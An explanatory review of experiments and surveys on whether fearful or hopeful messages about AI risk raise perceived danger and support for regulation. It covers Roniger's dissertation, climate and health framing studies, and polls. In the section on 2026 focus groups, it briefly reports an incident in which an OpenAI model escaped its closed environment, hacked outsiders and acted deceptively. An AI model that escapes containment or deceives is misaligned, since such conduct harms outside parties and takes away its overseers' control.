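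Despite its title, the study looks more like a test of reassurance than of hope. News that emissions have stopped growing suggests that the problem is becoming more manageable, but by itself gives readers nothing to do. The experiment is good evidence that such news can reduce motivation somewhat compared with bad news. It is weaker evidence that good news does harm compared with saying nothing, because the reported difference is between the optimistic and pessimistic messages, not the optimistic and neutral ones.

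Three experiments in Geiger and colleagues' analysis compared messages saying that the environment could stay as it is if people acted with messages about severe losses. The first kind did worse (*d* = −0.18, though this could be chance). If the difference is real, the experiments can't show whether the promise of an unchanged world discouraged people or the threat of loss motivated them.

In an experiment on a national sample, Feldman and Hart (2018) found that news texts and images about action on climate change increased hope, and that the texts also reduced fear and anger. This held for both liberals and conservatives, but how the emotions affected support for climate policies depended on a person's ideology. A writer who adds a paragraph about solutions is therefore likely to make some readers worry less, even if she doesn't intend to.

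### Optimistic and pessimistic endings

Another set of American experiments, published in 2020, changed only the ending of a climate message. In the first, 200 people read a text with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. Those who read the pessimistic ending rated the risk from global warming at 5.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.20 for the optimistic ending, a borderline statistically significant difference. In the second, 449 people watched one of two videos that differed only in the last six seconds, then read the matching text. The average risk rating was 5.56 for the pessimistic version and 5.17 for the optimistic one, and the statistical evidence for a difference was stronger. In both experiments, people also found the pessimistic version more emotionally intense.

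The third experiment measured the sense of efficacy of 1,115 people chosen to resemble the US population. It added a fatalistic ending, in which it was too late to turn things around. Participants then rated the statement "I believe my actions have an influence on climate change". Their answers did not differ detectably between the three endings, even though both bleaker endings were more intense to read than the optimistic one.

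The researchers nevertheless concluded from a mediation analysis that pessimistic endings increase people's belief that their actions matter. The analysis estimated that the endings raised this belief indirectly, by making readers more emotional. That estimate has the usual weakness of mediation analysis, since people who already think their actions matter may find any climate message more moving. The comparison of the groups is more reliable here, and it showed no increase in that belief.

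The label "pessimistic" is also a little misleading, because that ending still left open the possibility of turning things around, so the outcome stayed uncertain, as hope requires. The experiments show that a grimmer ending can leave people seeing more risk, but not that despair works better than hope. They also didn't measure whether anyone supported a policy or did anything as a result. They illustrate an earlier point by Chapman et al. (2017), that the argument between "go positive" and "go negative" oversimplifies the research on emotion.

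### More sharing, but not more trees

The largest test of a negative message, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), measured behaviour as well as opinion. It tried 11 interventions on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was an exercise meant to produce negative emotion. The control group read a passage from a literary text.

The negative exercise increased participants' stated willingness to share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain from any of the 11 approaches. There was a 94% probability that the true figure lay between 9.8% and 14.6%. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and the negative exercise appeared to reduce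 it.

The result is a reason not to treat willingness to share as a sign of willingness to make an effort. It is weaker evidence that negative emotion itself discourages effort, because the approaches that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest, and people may have had limited time for the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other approaches appeared to increase planting, while some approaches still appeared to reduce it.

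None of the 11 approaches was specifically a hope appeal, so the study didn't compare fear with hope either. The closest was perhaps the one about effective collective action. It seemed to strengthen belief in climate change among people who had little to begin with, but it wasn't among the approaches that increased tree planting, even after the adjustment for time.

### Fear first, hope after

A message can change tone as it goes. The communication researchers Robin Nabi and Melanie Green proposed the idea of emotional flow, the way a person's feelings change over the course of a message. *Narrative Messages and the Use of Emotional Appeals on Endometriosis Screening Intention* explains how this might work in a story. As the audience follows a character into trouble and out again, their changing feelings keep them involved and make the experience more intense. A warning would first use fear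 to show people why the subject matters, then hope to keep them from turning away.

Witte's extended parallel process model also requires a message to contain both a threat and a workable response. However, *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing* points out that theories of this kind tend to concentrate on fear. Nabi's idea adds the order of the feelings, and implies that what people feel at the end of a message may matter more than what they feel on average.

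Health researchers have had mixed results with messages that move from fear to reassurance. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* reports that Alam and So concluded such messages persuaded people better than fear alone. This doesn't necessarily favour reassurance in general, because vaccine messages usually tell people that the danger is small if they get the vaccine. That reassurance depends on people acting, while a statement that AI companies have things under control reassures them whether or not they act.

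*Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication* (Lee, Martinez and Bolls, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a video about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that moved from fear to hope. The video increased intentions to campaign for vaccination, for instance by supporting mandatory vaccines, but only among viewers who already thought the issue highly relevant to them. Lee and colleagues also point out that in another experiment, the message with emotional shifts differed in length from the one it was compared with, which could explain the result.

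In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues showed 86 students videos about COVID-19 vaccination and recorded their heart rate, sweating and frown muscle activity. Students showed more physical engagement with videos that had an emotional shift than with videos that were positive throughout. But they also responded with more scepticism and less hope, and had less favourable attitudes to a university vaccination policy. The sample was small, and the experiment didn't include a video that was negative throughout, so it can't show whether adding hope to a warning improves it.

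In a climate experiment included in Geiger and colleagues' analysis, Armbruster and co-authors combined information about efficacy with a description of either losses or gains. The version with losses worked best, even though it produced less hope than the version with gains. This supports pairing a threat with a means of dealing with it, but it doesn't show that the order matters or that people need to finish the message feeling good. Researchers have also tried moving from fear to hope in an article about AI.

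### What may not carry over from climate to AI

Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusions to climate change and ask for studies of other issues. Their findings may not apply to AI, partly because the climate audiences mostly accepted the problem. In the 63-country trial, average belief in climate change was about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effects were largely limited to people who weren't sceptics. Much of the public has heard less about extinction from AI than about climate change, and a hopeful message could persuade people who aren't yet worried that there is little to worry about.

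Climate campaigners also have better-tested pathways to describe. They can point to solar panels that already work and to a yearly emissions figure that shows whether things are improving. Someone writing about loss of control over AI can name laws and safety tests but can't yet show that these would be enough, so an honest description of the pathway will contain more uncertainty. Hope as Lazarus defined it allows for that uncertainty, but Snyder's kind may be harder to produce.

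Climate campaigners can also truthfully say that every effort counts, because each fraction of a degree of warming that people prevent reduces the harm. Warnings of human extinction usually describe an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so a reader may find it harder to see what her small contribution would achieve. Near-term harms from AI, such as damage to children, are more like climate change because partial progress reduces them.

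People can be hopeful about AI itself as well as about preventing its dangers. "AI could give us a flourishing future" may raise a listener's hopes for new medicines without raising her hopes for regulation. In the climate studies, hope about taking action was much more strongly linked to engagement than hope about climate change in general. The gap could be even wider for AI, since some of the general hope would be enthusiasm for the technology that campaigners want to restrain.

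## What happened when people read fearful and hopeful articles about AI risk?

The most direct test of fear against hope in messages about AI risk is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about the dangers of advanced AI: one fearful, one hopeful and one that moved from fear to hope. The fourth was the control. She then asked everyone how great they thought the danger was, which policies they supported, and whether they planned to read or talk about the subject.

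Roniger had one summer for the project. It was apparently the summer of 2023, since she modelled several questions on polls from that year. If so, her participants answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Other early studies of such messages had no control group. *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study that asked American and Dutch participants the same questions before and after a message about existential risk. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Answering questions about a danger can make people worry about it, and a control group that answers the same questions accounts for this effect. People may also report the change they think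 the researcher wants. Comparing several articles helps with this problem, because readers of each article have much the same reason to please the researcher.

### The three articles

Roniger wrote all three articles to keep them fairly comparable. Each one explained that AI seems to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because they get out of control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce the risks. The mixed article combined the two, with the fear first, in line with the idea of emotional flow.

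The hopeful article acknowledged the threat, so it wasn't pure reassurance. But it could still have reassured readers who thought the efforts it described were someone else's job.

The articles also gave readers different information. Only readers of the hope article learned that people were working on the problem and had some promising ideas. If the two groups disagreed about policy, the reason could be what they had learned rather than how they felt. Roniger tried to separate these explanations by asking participants which emotions they had felt while reading. Their answers also served as her manipulation check.

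### Fear raised perceived risk most

Participants rated the existential risk and the large-scale risk from AI on a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). They also estimated how likely each was within five years and within ten. The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Every measure of existential risk showed the same statistically significant differences between the groups.

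The averages don't show how answers changed at the ends of the scale. In the control group, 2% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fear article, or roughly 6 people against 27 in groups of about 300. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 11 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fear article also cut the share who answered "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

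Roniger advises campaigners to decide whether they want people to see as much risk as possible or only a certain level of it. If they want the public to take the subject seriously, an article that moves people from "extremely low" to the middle of the scale may be enough. A movement looking for a few very committed volunteers might care more about the 9%.

### Frightening articles were less believable

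In Roniger's mediation analysis, the articles raised perceived risk mainly by making readers feel afraid. But readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which worked against this effect because people who found an article less credible saw less risk.

An invented example shows how the two routes combine. Suppose the fear article raises fear by 1 point more than the hope article does, and each point of fear goes with 0.4 points more perceived risk. Suppose the fear article also scores 0.5 points lower on credibility, and each point of credibility goes with 0.2 points more perceived risk. The fear route then adds 0.4 points and the credibility route subtracts 0.1, so readers of the fear article perceive 0.3 points more risk than readers of the hope article. The difference would have been 0.4 points if readers had found the two articles equally credible.

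These estimates are vulnerable to confounding, as mediation estimates usually are, because a reader who already thinks AI is dangerous will probably find a warning both frightening and credible. Even so, a more believable warning would plausibly raise perceived risk further.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in the summer of 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. The argument in the first script was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

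Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked outsiders and acted deceptively. The second script described this incident instead of citing the executives. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

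This is weaker evidence than Roniger's because people were not randomly assigned to the two scripts. The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. But the evidence suggests that an alarming article written today could avoid part of the credibility problem Roniger found by describing something that has already happened.

### Did hope win more support for a regulator?

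Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulates AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Support was significantly higher in all three article groups than in the control group, but did not differ significantly among the three.

According to one summary of the experiment, a fearful tone raises perceived risk the most, while a more hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. The hope group did have the highest average support, but it would have come first about a third of the time even if the three articles had worked equally well.

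Hopeful feelings don't seem to explain the hope article's higher average. In Roniger's analysis, people who felt more fear supported the regulator more. She attributes the higher average at least partly to the article's readers finding it more credible and thinking regulation would be more effective. The hope article may have done well because it strengthened this belief that regulation would work, which research on fear appeals calls response efficacy. A writer could give readers the same information without a cheerful tone.

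Even this explanation is uncertain, because people who already favour a regulator are likely to say that regulation works. Their belief may be a result of their support as well as a cause of it.

The result is also mildly surprising under Witte's model, which predicts avoidance when frightened people see no remedy. The fear article covered only the risks, yet its readers supported a regulator more than the control group did. The survey itself may have supplied the missing remedy, because Roniger named a specific one and compared it to an agency most Americans know before asking readers for their opinion. People who read the same article in a newspaper would not get that prompt.

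Perceived risk doesn't fully explain support for regulation, either. Roniger says that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less, and she recommends research on how to win their support. In the 2026 focus groups, conservatives who had heard about present and future dangers accepted regulation only grudgingly. They preferred specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems or a "kill switch" for emergencies, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently. Engagious quotes one woman who asked who was "regulating the regulators". Both reactions suggest that people's views on regulation depend on whether they trust those who would carry it out, and that making people more afraid of AI wouldn't increase that trust.

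### What 300 people per group can detect

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that two articles work equally well, or that the experiment was too small to show which works better. A power calculation helps to tell these apart by giving the smallest true difference that an experiment of a certain size would usually detect. For two groups of *n* people each, the formula is approximately

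smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

The answer is in standard deviations. The 1.96 is the usual cut-off for statistical significance, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass that cut-off 80% of the time. The square root is the standard error, or how much the gap between two group averages would vary by chance from one experiment to the next.

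With 1,200 people in four groups, *n* is about 300 and √(2/300) is about 0.082. The smallest detectable difference is therefore 2.80 × 0.082, or about 0.23 standard deviations. If answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about a third of a point.

A gap of 0.23 between two articles that warn of the same danger would be large. The average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis had an effect of 0.29, and many of those experiments compared a frightening message with a neutral one or with nothing. The average attempt to raise hope about climate change increased engagement by only 0.08. Roniger's experiment was big enough to show that reading an article about AI risk made a moderate difference compared with reading none, but it was probably too small to rank the articles on support for regulation.

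If the hope article produced 0.1 standard deviations more support than the fear article, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 23% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the experiment would need about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 across all four groups.

So the hope article could have an advantage that the experiment didn't detect. The margin of error on the difference between any two groups is about 0.16 standard deviations in each direction. If the hope group had scored 0.1 higher than the fear group, for example, the data would fit anything from a small disadvantage for the hope article (−0.06) to a clear advantage (0.26). The results make a very large difference unlikely, but a campaigner who wants support for a regulator can't use them to choose between the articles.

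### Fear did most for a pause

Roniger also gave participants a short overview of different opinions on a six-month pause in certain AI development, then asked for their own. Here the fear article had the strongest effect. People who felt more fear were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to.

The contrast with the regulator makes some sense, because if efforts to control AI are promising, it is reasonable to want an agency to oversee them and unnecessary to halt development in the meantime. Someone who has read only about the dangers has less reason to think existing efforts will be enough. This explanation goes beyond Roniger's data, but it suggests that a campaigner should know which policy she wants before she chooses a tone, since an article that works well in a campaign for a regulator might work poorly in a campaign to stop training new models.

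Older people and women were also significantly more likely to support the pause.

### Small gains in reading and talking

Roniger ended by asking people how likely they were, in the next six months, to look for more information about the risks of AI and to start a conversation about them. Both the fear article's readers and the hope article's readers had significantly stronger intentions than the control group, though the effects were fairly small. People who felt more fear or more hope said they were more likely to do both.

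On average, the fear article increased readers' interest in reading more, whereas avoidance would have reduced it. Some readers may still have avoided the subject, because an average can rise even if a minority lose interest.

The mixed article came second on perceived risk and was not the strongest for either policy, and the gains in intentions that Roniger reports are for the fear and hope articles. These results are a little disappointing for the theory of emotional flow, but they come from only one mixed article, and the theory may suit a story with characters better than a newspaper-style explanation.

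### How much can one article per emotion show?

Roniger used one article to test fear and another to test hope, so if the hope article happened to be better written, the difference in quality would look like a difference between hope and fear. When a reader raised this, she agreed that the articles certainly differed in other ways and pointed to her questions about emotion as a partial solution. Those questions can show that people who felt afraid answered differently, but not how people would have responded to another frightening article.

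Roniger also measured ten outcomes: two ratings of risk, four estimates of likelihood, views on two policies, and two intentions. Comparing four groups in pairs gives six comparisons per outcome, or 60 in all. Even if the articles had no effect, about three of the 60 would pass the usual test for significance on average. This matters more for the small effects on intentions. It is not a serious problem for the finding on perceived risk, where several measures agreed and the effect was clear. Roniger says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing among statistical methods, and she asks readers to treat the results with caution.

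People answered questions soon after reading, and the experiment did not measure what they did later, such as whether they read more, talked to a friend or supported a real bill. The dissertation is also unpublished, so journal reviewers have not examined it.

### What has changed since, and what a new trial would need

Nobody seems to have published a later randomised trial comparing fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk. Repeating Roniger's experiment today might well give different results. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, an October 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. When so many people already agree, an article has less room to raise support. The fear article would also have new material, including the Hugging Face incident.

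Recent experiments on related questions show how researchers could improve the design. One, *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, compared fearful and hopeful messages about testing sewage for the virus that causes COVID-19. It included a purely informational message so the researchers could see what an emotional tone added to the facts. They also checked that people found all the messages about equally informative. The same check would help with the main weakness of Roniger's articles.

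A hopeful text may make people hardly more hopeful than a plain description of something useful, which is a risk for anyone planning a trial on AI. In the study's manipulation check, the fear message produced more fear than the informational message (an average of 1.73 against 1.36), but the hope message did not produce significantly more hope (2.10 against 1.93, a difference that was not statistically significant). Without the informational message, the researchers would have seen only that the hope message produced more hope than the fear message (2.10 against 1.84), and they might have concluded that it had worked.

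A researcher could avoid relying on a single text by copying the method of Hoes and Gilardi (2025). Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed each participant five headlines with their opening lines. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different things in the same style. Hoes and Gilardi also registered their hypotheses in advance. But their positive headlines were about what AI can do well, not about preventing its dangers, so the study didn't test hope as Roniger's did. The difference can matter for policy. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation, whereas Roniger's hope article raised it.

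A new trial could also record something participants do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI's economic effects with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and examined whether participants signed petitions on Change.org as well as what they believed. Signing a petition takes little effort, but it is an action that researchers can count.

Fear and hope may not be the only emotions worth comparing. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial varied the harm, not the emotion, so it doesn't show that making people angry would make them act. But a new experiment could include an article meant to make readers angry, such as one about companies that keep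 building systems they have publicly called dangerous.

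## Does good news about AI weaken support for regulating it?

Roniger's hopeful article was about managing the risks of AI. Other good news is about the technology itself, such as its promise for medicine, and may not mention risk. The positive headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment and a techno-optimist script in the 2026 focus groups were both of this second kind.

People who hope that rules will work have an obvious reason to support them. Optimism about AI could raise or lower support for regulation, since people who want AI's benefits might want rules to protect those benefits or might want the government not to interfere. In experiments so far, good news about AI has reduced support for regulation slightly at most, and bad news has raised it by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

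### Good news about AI and energy

The main evidence that good news might weaken support for regulation comes from an experiment on AI and the environment. In 2025, Brodeur and colleagues gave 2,142 Americans one of four short texts or, in the control group, no text. The good news was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does. One text of each kind cited a scientific source and the other a news article, but the type of source made almost no difference to the answers.

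Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100. The effects in the table are differences from the control group, in points.

| Question | Control average | Good news | Bad news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be good or bad for the environment? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should the government fund AI-enabled heating and cooling? | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
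| Will AI be good or bad for humanity? | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of good news, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +1, so the drop could be due to chance. The result for bad news is a little stronger. It passes a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the direction the researchers predicted, but narrowly fails the usual two-sided test.

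The comparison between the two groups of readers is more reliable. They ended up 9.7 points apart on regulation, more than chance would plausibly explain. Judging by the standard errors, answers had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the gap is about 0.19 standard deviations, of which good news accounts for 0.08 and bad news for 0.11.

The 4-point drop in support for stricter rules, if real, is small compared with the change in beliefs. Good news made readers about 20 points more positive about AI's effect on the environment, yet they still favoured stricter rules, averaging about 37 on a scale where zero is neutral. The good news raised support for subsidies by much more than 4 points, perhaps partly because the text and the subsidy both concerned energy use in buildings. Still, the result suggests that good news increases people's willingness to fund a technology more than their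 willingness to deregulate it.

The experiment may also overstate how much good news would hurt a campaign about loss of control. The texts and the proposed rules both concerned the environment, so the good news gave readers a direct reason to think the rules less necessary. Those readers did not become detectably more optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and a story about efficient buildings seems unlikely to make anyone less worried about losing control of AI. Readers of the bad news did become more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, perhaps because that text was about AI in general.

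### Articles about benefits and risks

An experiment from May 2024 used broader messages. About 1,700 Americans read a roughly 400-word mock news article on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and another 1,330 read only a short definition. The benefits article described better medical diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and teaching tailored to each student. The risks article covered the same subjects, and one risk it described was that students might no longer learn to write. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported developing AI further and how important it was for the federal government to regulate that development.

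Reading about the benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points. It did not significantly change how important regulation seemed, although the researchers had predicted a decrease. Reading about the risks lowered support for development by 0.67 points and raised the perceived importance of regulation by 0.21. A rough calculation from the reported *p*-value puts that rise at about 0.12 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of bad news in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment.

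The two experiments' results on good news seem to conflict, but the second experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the first one's. It had 829 people in the benefits group and 1,330 in the control group. A power calculation like the one for Roniger's experiment puts the smallest difference the second experiment would usually detect at about 0.12 standard deviations. It would detect a drop of 0.08 only about half the time, but would almost certainly detect a drop of 0.2 or more.

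The comparison with the control group has another weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so this rule removed no one from it. If people who skim also care less about regulation, removing them would have raised the benefits group's average and could have hidden a small drop. The comparison between the two articles is safer because the same rule applied to both groups.

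### Single sentences in 2020

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment from March 2020, before ChatGPT, with 1,936 American adults. Some participants read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a control group read neither.

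The outcome was the average of three answers, on developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether (scored in reverse). People who read the social progress sentence were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to AI than those who read the Pandora's box sentence, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. People who read both sentences fell between those two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning benefits weakens a warning.

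Pictures made a difference only in combination with the sentences. Support was highest when the progress sentence came with images of Siri and Amazon's Alexa, and lowest when the Pandora's box sentence came with images of killer robots from films. These two groups differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, but they were the most extreme of 16 combinations, and comparing only the extremes usually exaggerates the true difference.

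The experiment provides little evidence about regulation, because its only question about restricting AI was about a ban, and few people who want safety tests also want to ban AI altogether. It is useful mainly as an early sign that a single message tends to have modest effects.

### Why many optimists still want regulation

Many people who expect AI to go well still want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 American adults from February and March 2026. Among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country over the next ten years, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it. The figure was 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 83% for those who expected a very negative impact.

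The 43% is imprecise because only about 90 people, 7% of the sample, expected a very positive impact, which makes the margin of error roughly 13 percentage points. Of these optimists, 53% thought the current amount of regulation was about right, and very few thought there was too much.

This finding is compatible with the idea that good news weakens support, because the 43% is the share of optimists who want more regulation, while the experiments estimate how much support changes when people read good news. Suppose that 65 people in a town of 100 want more regulation, everyone reads an article about AI's benefits, and 4 of the 65 change their minds. The good news would have reduced support, but a poll taken afterwards would find a more optimistic town in which a majority of 61 people still wanted more regulation.

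The survey is consistent with the experiments, since more optimistic people were less likely to want more regulation. But the 40-point gap between the most and least optimistic groups is much too large to treat as the effect of optimism. Republicans were more positive about AI than Democrats and less likely to say that the government had done too little, so party explains some of the gap. Some people may also expect AI to go well because they think the government already regulates it adequately.

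A second wave of the survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want rules for it. In June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users of AI expected it to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet 63% of the heavy users said the government had done too little, as did 71% of the non-users. Among all adults the figure was 68%, up from 65% in the spring, a change within the margin of error.

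Evidence from Germany is similar. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, about 90% of whom wanted legal requirements for AI. They fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. In the model, people who believed that AI would make everyday life easier were much less likely to fear losing control of it. But that belief explained almost none of the variation in support for legal requirements, while opinions on whether the planned EU rules were strict enough explained about a third.

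The German question allowed only yes or no, and nine in ten people said yes, which left little variation to explain. A question about how strict the law should be might have separated optimists from pessimists more clearly. Still, people can consistently want both AI and rules for it, just as most people who value medicines also want a regulator to test them.

### The case for positive visions

Some people who worry about AI risk think the public hears too much about disaster. They point out that films about AI are almost always bleak, because a story about things going well is hard to sell. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 34% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Advocates of positive visions want to accompany the warnings with descriptions of a future in which AI has helped to cure diseases, feed people and give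 every student a tutor.

They claim that this would increase support for AI safety by giving people something to work towards as well as something to avoid. They also claim that it would make the field more attractive to talented recruits, and that rival countries would find it easier to cooperate on a shared goal than on a shared threat.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that fear isn't enough to motivate people and that they also need an inspiring idea of what they are working for. His example was that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Amodei has a commercial interest in enthusiasm for AI, and he acknowledged that talk of benefits from an AI company can look like propaganda. But the essay isn't only promotional, because it also presents the risks as the main obstacle to the future he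 described.

People who want AI's benefits may simply want them sooner. The prospect of AI curing cancer supports safety rules only if the audience also believes that the cures depend on the rules. Otherwise, a cancer patient could reasonably conclude that regulation will lead to deaths by delaying treatment. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives this worry some support, since the good news made people more willing to spend public money on the technology but no more willing to regulate it.

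Audiences may also find positive visions hard to believe. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars, who thought that most positive stories about AI were either overly optimistic or treated the technology as magic. They wanted more realistic stories about what people might hope for from AI in everyday life, and thought such stories were rare because they attract less attention. The interviews didn't test how audiences respond, but credibility mattered in Roniger's experiment on warnings, and it probably matters at least as much for promises.

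### Do people respond better to gains than to losses?

Advocates of positive visions sometimes cite research on gain and loss framing, which compares two ways of giving the same advice. A gain-framed message describes what people get by following the advice, such as "sunscreen keeps your skin healthy." A loss-framed message describes what they lose by ignoring it, such as "without sunscreen you risk skin cancer."

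Evidence is mixed on whether gain frames work better than loss frames. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* describes an analysis of 94 published studies in which gain frames were better at encouraging people to exercise, quit smoking and take steps to prevent skin cancer, but says it is debatable whether either frame consistently changes behaviour. O’Keefe and Wu (2012), in *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection*, pooled 33 comparisons on skin cancer prevention, with 4,168 people, and found no significant difference between the frames.

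Other reviews also found no advantage for gain frames. *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies, found no significant difference between gain and loss frames in attitudes or intentions. Loss frames were better at getting people to take steps to detect cancer, especially breast and cervical cancer, though the advantage faded over time. Brodeur and colleagues cite Homar and Cvelbar's review of 47 studies on environmental questions, in which loss frames had more effect on self-reported outcomes such as attitudes.

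People who favour frightening messages cite loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Losing $20, for example, hurts more than winning $20 pleases. Early research on this used hypothetical gambles with modest stakes and known odds. Nobody knows the odds of human extinction, and the stakes are hard to imagine, so it isn't clear that the same psychology applies.

A gain-framed message about sunscreen praises the protective measure, but a vision of AI curing cancer praises the thing that campaigners want to protect people from, or at least regulate. It is closer to a message about how pleasant it is to lie in the sun. Even strong evidence for gain frames therefore wouldn't show that such a vision makes people want safety rules.

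A true gain frame for AI policy would describe the benefits of the policy. These invented messages show the difference.

| Message | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| "AI could cure most cancers within your lifetime." | Benefits of the technology |
| "If Congress requires safety tests, we can have AI that cures cancers and stays under human control." | Benefits of the policy |
| "If Congress doesn't require safety tests, we could lose control of AI and every cure it might have found." | Losses from having no policy |

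No published experiment seems to have compared messages like these. The two about Congress both say that the cures depend on safety tests, so any difference in their effects would be due to framing. Comparing the first two would show whether the condition matters. If the plain promise about cancer lowered support for safety tests and the conditional one raised it, that would be some evidence for Amodei's kind of argument, and campaigners would know to keep the condition in the same sentence as the cure.

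### When companies say they are handling it

Good news can also be a promise by AI companies to be careful. Such reassurance might work differently from the false hope studied in the climate surveys, which asked about trust in nature and technology.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental laws, about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined.

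Companies may understand this. In an article for Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), one of the three researchers explains that firms may do more than the law requires to prevent stricter laws. By acting first, they signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are trying to solve the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

The condition about nearly all companies makes sense, because if only half an industry has promised to pollute less, a law is still the obvious way to deal with the rest. Roniger's hopeful article described efforts already under way but didn't reduce support for a regulator. Readers may similarly have thought the efforts promising but far from complete. This is a guess, because her experiment didn't vary how complete the efforts seemed.

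The White House accord of September 2026 is a current example of a voluntary measure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who said the companies had agreed to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force.

It's hard to predict whether the accord will reduce demand for legislation. Voters might conclude that nearly every AI company has joined if they think only of a few famous American ones, but not if they also think of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Some liberals in the 2026 focus groups doubted that companies would obey even government measures, and people with those doubts may take little comfort from a voluntary promise. The accord could even make some people more worried, because they might reason that companies wouldn't accept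 outside auditors unless the danger were real.

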